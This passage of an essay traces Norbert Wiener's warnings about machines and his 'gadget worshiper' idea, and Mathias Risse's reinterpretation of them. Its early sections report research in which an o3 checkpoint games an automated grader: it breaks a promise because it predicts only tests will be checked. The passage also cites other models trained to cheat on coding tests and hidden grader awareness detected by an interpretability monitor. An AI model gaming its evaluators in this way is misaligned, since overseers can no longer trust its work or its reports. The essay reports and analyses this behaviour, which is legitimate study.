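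OpenAI presumably did not mean to build a model that would disregard the company's leadership to please a grader. Samuel could answer that the engineers put in the grader and a procedure for raising the score, and that everything else follows from those. He would be right, but his principle would then offer the engineers very little reassurance. Højmark and colleagues measure only how far the model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. They leave open whether it treats approval as an end or as a means to something else, and their experiment does not show that the model has a will.

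The results support Wiener's expectation that a learning machine will serve its criterion of merit at the expense of other things. They fit less well with his 1960 diagnosis, which blamed such disasters on incomplete communication about the purpose. In one run, which Højmark and colleagues picked out as a striking example, the late checkpoint's written reasoning included both the leadership's view that any broken commitment is a failure and a prediction that the grader would only run tests on the code. The model then made the promise and broke it. It already had the information about what its developers wanted, so a fuller explanation would not have helped, and they would have had to change what the training rewarded.

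This evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers did not broadly check whether their documents had altered the models in unintended ways. But they found a similar pattern in two other models, which the research group Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one question of style, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

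### Wiener's remedies

The simplest remedy in the 1964 book is a handle that lets a person take control from the machine. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car controlled by photoelectric devices unless he could take over if it headed for a tree. This works only if the passenger sees the tree in time. In the 1960 article, Wiener warned that a car may already have hit a wall by the time its driver can react.

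Fail-safe devices work without anyone having to react, because their designers decide in advance how a machine should fail. A pump that breaks down, for instance, empties itself of water instead of exploding. Wiener considered this legitimate and useful against a danger people already understand, but of very little value against one nobody has recognized. In the war game, a rule that rejects any plan without survivors would stop plan A but would not protect the neutral country.

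Wiener also wanted to divide work between people and machines, with people setting the purposes. People can also work with vague ideas that a computer of his day would have rejected as formless, and his examples were poems, novels and paintings. Language models now write poems and act on loosely worded requests, so this division no longer holds as he described it. Wiener expected to have to revise it, since he wrote that people must adapt machines to new conditions "again and again".

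Wiener relied on human critics for work without a clear test of success. He considered a mechanical test for translation, in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, another translates it back, and someone compares the result with the original. He called the test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines that returned every text unchanged, for example, would pass it. He therefore wanted an expert translator to teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does, until perhaps it needed only an occasional refresher course. He was stricter about medicine, where he predicted that a permanent policy of letting machines complete diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths.

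Such a critic can check the work of a translating machine, however fast it is, because a draft can wait until somebody reads it, but a military decision may not be able to wait. Burck reports that Johnson and Kobler feared military computers would react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge. Wiener ends his discussion of critics by reminding readers that atomic warfare has no experts, so his best remedy is unavailable in the case he feared most.

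Even at a desk, a critic with a growing pile of drafts is tempted to skim. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger of computers getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness". An organizer who wants to avoid blame might even prefer a critic who approves everything, because the critic would be the one who signed.

Another drawback of teaching by a critic is that the critic's approval becomes the machine's criterion of merit. The o3 results suggest that such a machine might learn to satisfy the critic instead of doing good work, wherever the critic could not tell the difference. This is an extrapolation, because the grader in those experiments was automatic. Reading the machine's written reasoning would expose only some cases. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of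 the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In 1960 Wiener asked that people's understanding of their machines keep up with the machines' performance. For a critic of present-day models, that would mean tools for examining their internal activity have to improve as fast as the models do.

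## Who has used the phrase since 1964

Few writers seem to have used "gadget worshiper", Wiener's name for people who want obedient machines, since 1964, although his 1960 warning about the purpose put into a machine became a standard quotation in writing about AI risk. Mathias Risse of Harvard, the philosopher who has written most about the term, extends it to people who don't command anyone.

### The first reviewers

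Early reviewers such as J. Michael Crichton did not mention the gadget worshiper. In *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, a review published in Harvard's student newspaper in the spring of 1964, Crichton called the book "both fascinating and frustrating". He praised its discussion of ethics in the age of automation, but complained that Wiener bounds from idea to idea like a mountain goat and treats religion only secondarily.

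Neville Moray, who reviewed the 1965 London edition for the Catholic journal *New Blackfriars*, wrote that Wiener cared passionately about "the abrogation of responsibility to the machine by man". This is the gadget worshiper's second motive, though Moray attributed it to man in general. David Bakan, writing in the reviews section of the religion and science journal *Zygon* in 1967, began with the old fear that people will come to worship the product of their own hands. He also noted that a machine may be "eminently obedient" and still bring consequences nobody anticipated, but he did not discuss the master who wants to be obeyed.

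The omission may mean little, because these were short reviews of a short book, which Bakan thought was more like a preface to a book. But Moray and Bakan both quoted Wiener's motto, "Render unto man the things which are man's", which continues with the same rule for the computer. The motto is on page 73, where Wiener also returns to the gadget worshiper.

### The lines that traveled

The motto also appears in Penguin Random House's description of the book. Another popular line comes from page 69, where Wiener says that the future will not be "a comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on us. *Robot Makes Free* (Nemenyi, 2023) uses it as an epigraph, and The Marginalian (2019) quotes it in an admiring essay. In that line Wiener is criticizing the gadget-minded person, who hopes for a rest. A reader who knew only these two lines would think that Wiener wanted a sensible division of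 labor and disapproved of laziness, and would not learn about the boss with meek subordinates. Other writers have borrowed the golem, in one case to explain Facebook, without mentioning the gadget worshiper.

Zachary Braiterman, a professor of religion at Syracuse University, uses the term in his blog post *Cybernetics (God and Golem)* (2012). He says that Wiener wanted to preserve the human element in systems of people and machines, against those Wiener called "gadget worshippers". This fits page 73, where the gadget worshiper is one of two extremes that Wiener rejects, but it leaves out Wiener's points about power and blame. In a 2022 note on the book, another reader named the passage as a favorite but called its targets "gadget lovers".

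### Risse's question

Risse (2023), in *God, Golem, and Gadget Worshippers*, asks how technology can play the wrong role in the search for a meaningful life. The chapter is part of his book *Political Theory of the Digital Age*, which uses Wiener's hammock line as an epigraph.

Risse takes his account of meaning from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. For Nozick, some things are valuable in themselves, as a painting is when its parts form a unified whole, but a life gets its meaning from its connections to valuable things outside it. One can then ask what gives those things their meaning, and ask the same about each answer. Religions can end these questions with an infinite god, since there is nothing larger for such a god to be connected to.

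Nozick assumed that no such god exists and looked for the nearest thing a finite life could offer, which he called "limited transcendence". A person goes beyond her present limits in stages, perhaps by learning a skill or forming a friendship, and she may stop when she has found enough. Luck affects where she starts, but what she adds later depends largely on her choices. Risse's example of such luck is Prince Charles, who mattered from birth to everyone who cares about the British monarchy.

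Technology is involved in nearly all of those choices. Risse borrows three kinds of involvement from the philosopher Don Ihde. Eyeglasses become part of how the wearer sees, a thermometer has to be read, and people treat a piano or a smartphone almost as a companion. A cook depends on all three, since she uses tools that extend her hands, reads timers and looks after her kitchen. It would therefore be pointless to demand an "authentic" search for meaning without technology. If technology can be involved in the wrong way, the fault must lie in how it affects a person's choices, and Risse's first example is gadget worship.

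### From the organizer to anyone

Risse quotes Wiener on a "particular type of engineer and organizer of engineering" but adds that the term gadget worshiper is not limited to such people. In his summary of the chapter, "gadget worshippers" (his spelling) are people who "surrender control over their lives to machines" more than the machines' abilities justify.

Risse's definition omits the master with his meek subordinates and keeps the wish to avoid responsibility, which Risse presents as the reason gadget worshippers build machines. Wiener had offered it as only one of two motives. Risse then calls Eichmann an extreme example and turns to "a more mundane worry", the belief that automation will spare people difficult thinking. He ascribes this belief to gadget worshippers, whereas Wiener ascribed it to gadget-minded people.

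Three invented cases show how much the change matters:

| Case | Gadget worshiper in Wiener's sense? | In the sense of Risse's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| A factory owner replaces his workers with machines he understands well, because machines never object | Yes | No |
| An official adopts a risk score so that nobody can blame her for releasing a defendant | Yes, if one motive is enough | Doubtful, since she gives up a decision about somebody else's life |
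| A student lets an unreliable chatbot choose her career | No | Yes |

The factory owner has more control than before and his workers have less. Because he has surrendered nothing, he no longer counts as a gadget worshiper, although Wiener described him at more length than anyone else. The student's case also differs from most of Wiener's examples, because she mainly harms herself, while in those examples the harm falls on someone other than the decision maker, such as the prisoner before the firing squad.

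Risse also changes the remedy, advising people to question their choices, find out how far gadget worship drives them, and eventually embrace some of those choices as their own. This is good advice for the student, but the factory owner could follow it honestly and conclude that he likes being obeyed.

Risse partly answers this by agreeing with Nozick that an ethical life has more meaning. In Nozick's words, an ethical person connects "to another's value as value", which a man who treats his staff as extensions of himself does not do. But this shows only that the owner's life could mean more than it does, and he may not mind that. A labor law would probably help his workers more than his self-examination would.

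Risse addresses accountability in a note, which refers readers to Helen Nissenbaum's "Accountability in a Computerized Society" for the side of gadget worship that erodes it. There is also a case for widening the term that he does not make. In 1964, machines that could replace subordinates were for large organizations, but today anyone with a phone can give orders to a program, so ordinary people can also indulge a wish for servants who obey without objection. A definition that included them would cover far more people than Wiener had in mind and still keep the wish for obedience, which Risse's definition drops.

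### When the machine really is better

Another difficulty is that the definition depends on how capable machines are. In his conclusion, Risse says that people become gadget worshippers "by overestimating what machines can do". If that is the fault, a habit could stop counting as gadget worship just because machines had improved, since someone who defers to a machine that judges better than she does has not overestimated it.

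Risse considers such a machine in discussing general AI, a system that can do roughly what people can do in every field and might come to surpass them. He is interested in it because it resembles the infinite being that Nozick did without, and people might look for significance by attaching themselves to it. But he argues that it would still be finite and would have learned from data about the life its users already share. He also doubts that questions about personal significance have a single most intelligent answer.

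Risse concludes that the situation is not qualitatively different from the one Wiener faced. Anyone who surrenders choices to a powerful system, instead of merely taking its advice, "ceases to make choices in any interesting sense", however good the system's analysis is. Risse therefore objects to the surrender itself, and his argument doesn't need the reference to what machines can do. Wiener's complaint also applies however good the machine is, since an official can use even an accurate score to avoid responsibility.

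Risse remarks that whoever invests in building a general AI will already have put their own interests into it to a considerable degree. He does not call these investors gadget worshipers, although they are closer to Wiener's type than the people who defer to the AI. He also quotes the novelist David Foster Wallace, who told a graduating class that everybody worships something and warned, "Worship power, you will end up feeling weak and afraid." The warning would suit Wiener's "priests of power", but Wallace is concerned with what worship does to the worshiper.

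Risse gives the same advice about a third danger, which is far from Wiener's concern with engineers. He takes it from the social critic Ivan Illich and the medievalist Barry Sanders, who argued that written texts taught people to see themselves as individuals with a life story, and that computers may undo this.

He also reads Wiener too strictly in one respect. He concludes from "The Monkey's Paw" that machines should never be trusted with decisions, but Wiener thought that a well-taught machine might eventually translate with little supervision.

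The chapter does not seem to have brought the phrase into wider use. Eggert (2025), reviewing the book, calls Wiener one of its "patron saints" and illustrates this with Wiener's 1950 remark that people will not get the right answers unless they ask the right questions.

### Wiener in histories of AI risk

Writers on AI risk know Wiener mainly for what he said about purposes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes him on this in *Human Compatible* (2019), as does Brian Christian in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). The gadget worshiper does not feature as prominently in either book.

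One probable reason is that an engineer can act on a warning about goals. In the war game described earlier, a programmer who learns that the score ignores survivors can add points for them. If he is told instead that he is impatient with human limitations, he has nothing to fix in the code and will probably deny it. The warning also applies to a well-meaning owner of a bottle factory, and anyone can test it by comparing what he wanted with what he got, whereas a critic would have to know why he bought the machine to call him a gadget worshiper.

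The wording may have mattered too. The 1960 warning fits into one sentence and makes sense by itself, while Wiener describes the gadget worshiper over about three pages, directly after a discussion of sorcery that many engineers would have found strange. "Gadget" also suggests a kitchen tool or a new phone, which makes the gadget worshiper sound like someone who enjoys buying devices.

But the more popular warning, to make sure that the machine has the purpose "which we really desire", doesn't specify who "we" are. A master who gets exactly what he wants from his machine has met this condition, even if he wants to ruin somebody. In 1964 Wiener also worried about this kind of master.

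The psychologist Steven Pinker puts more emphasis on people in his reading of Wiener. In "Tech Prophecy", an essay in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection by writers whom Wiener had inspired, Pinker treats him chiefly as a thinker about the power of ideas and a critic of society. According to a note by Risse, Pinker holds that Wiener was right not to have worries about machines beyond those he had, and that we should concentrate on what people do with them.

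This reading suits the gadget worshiper, whose faults are all human. It suits the bottle factory less well, because the owner means no harm and the trouble comes from how the machine carries out his order. Wiener's account of the gadget worshiper also depends on what machines are like, since they delight the man by not talking back.
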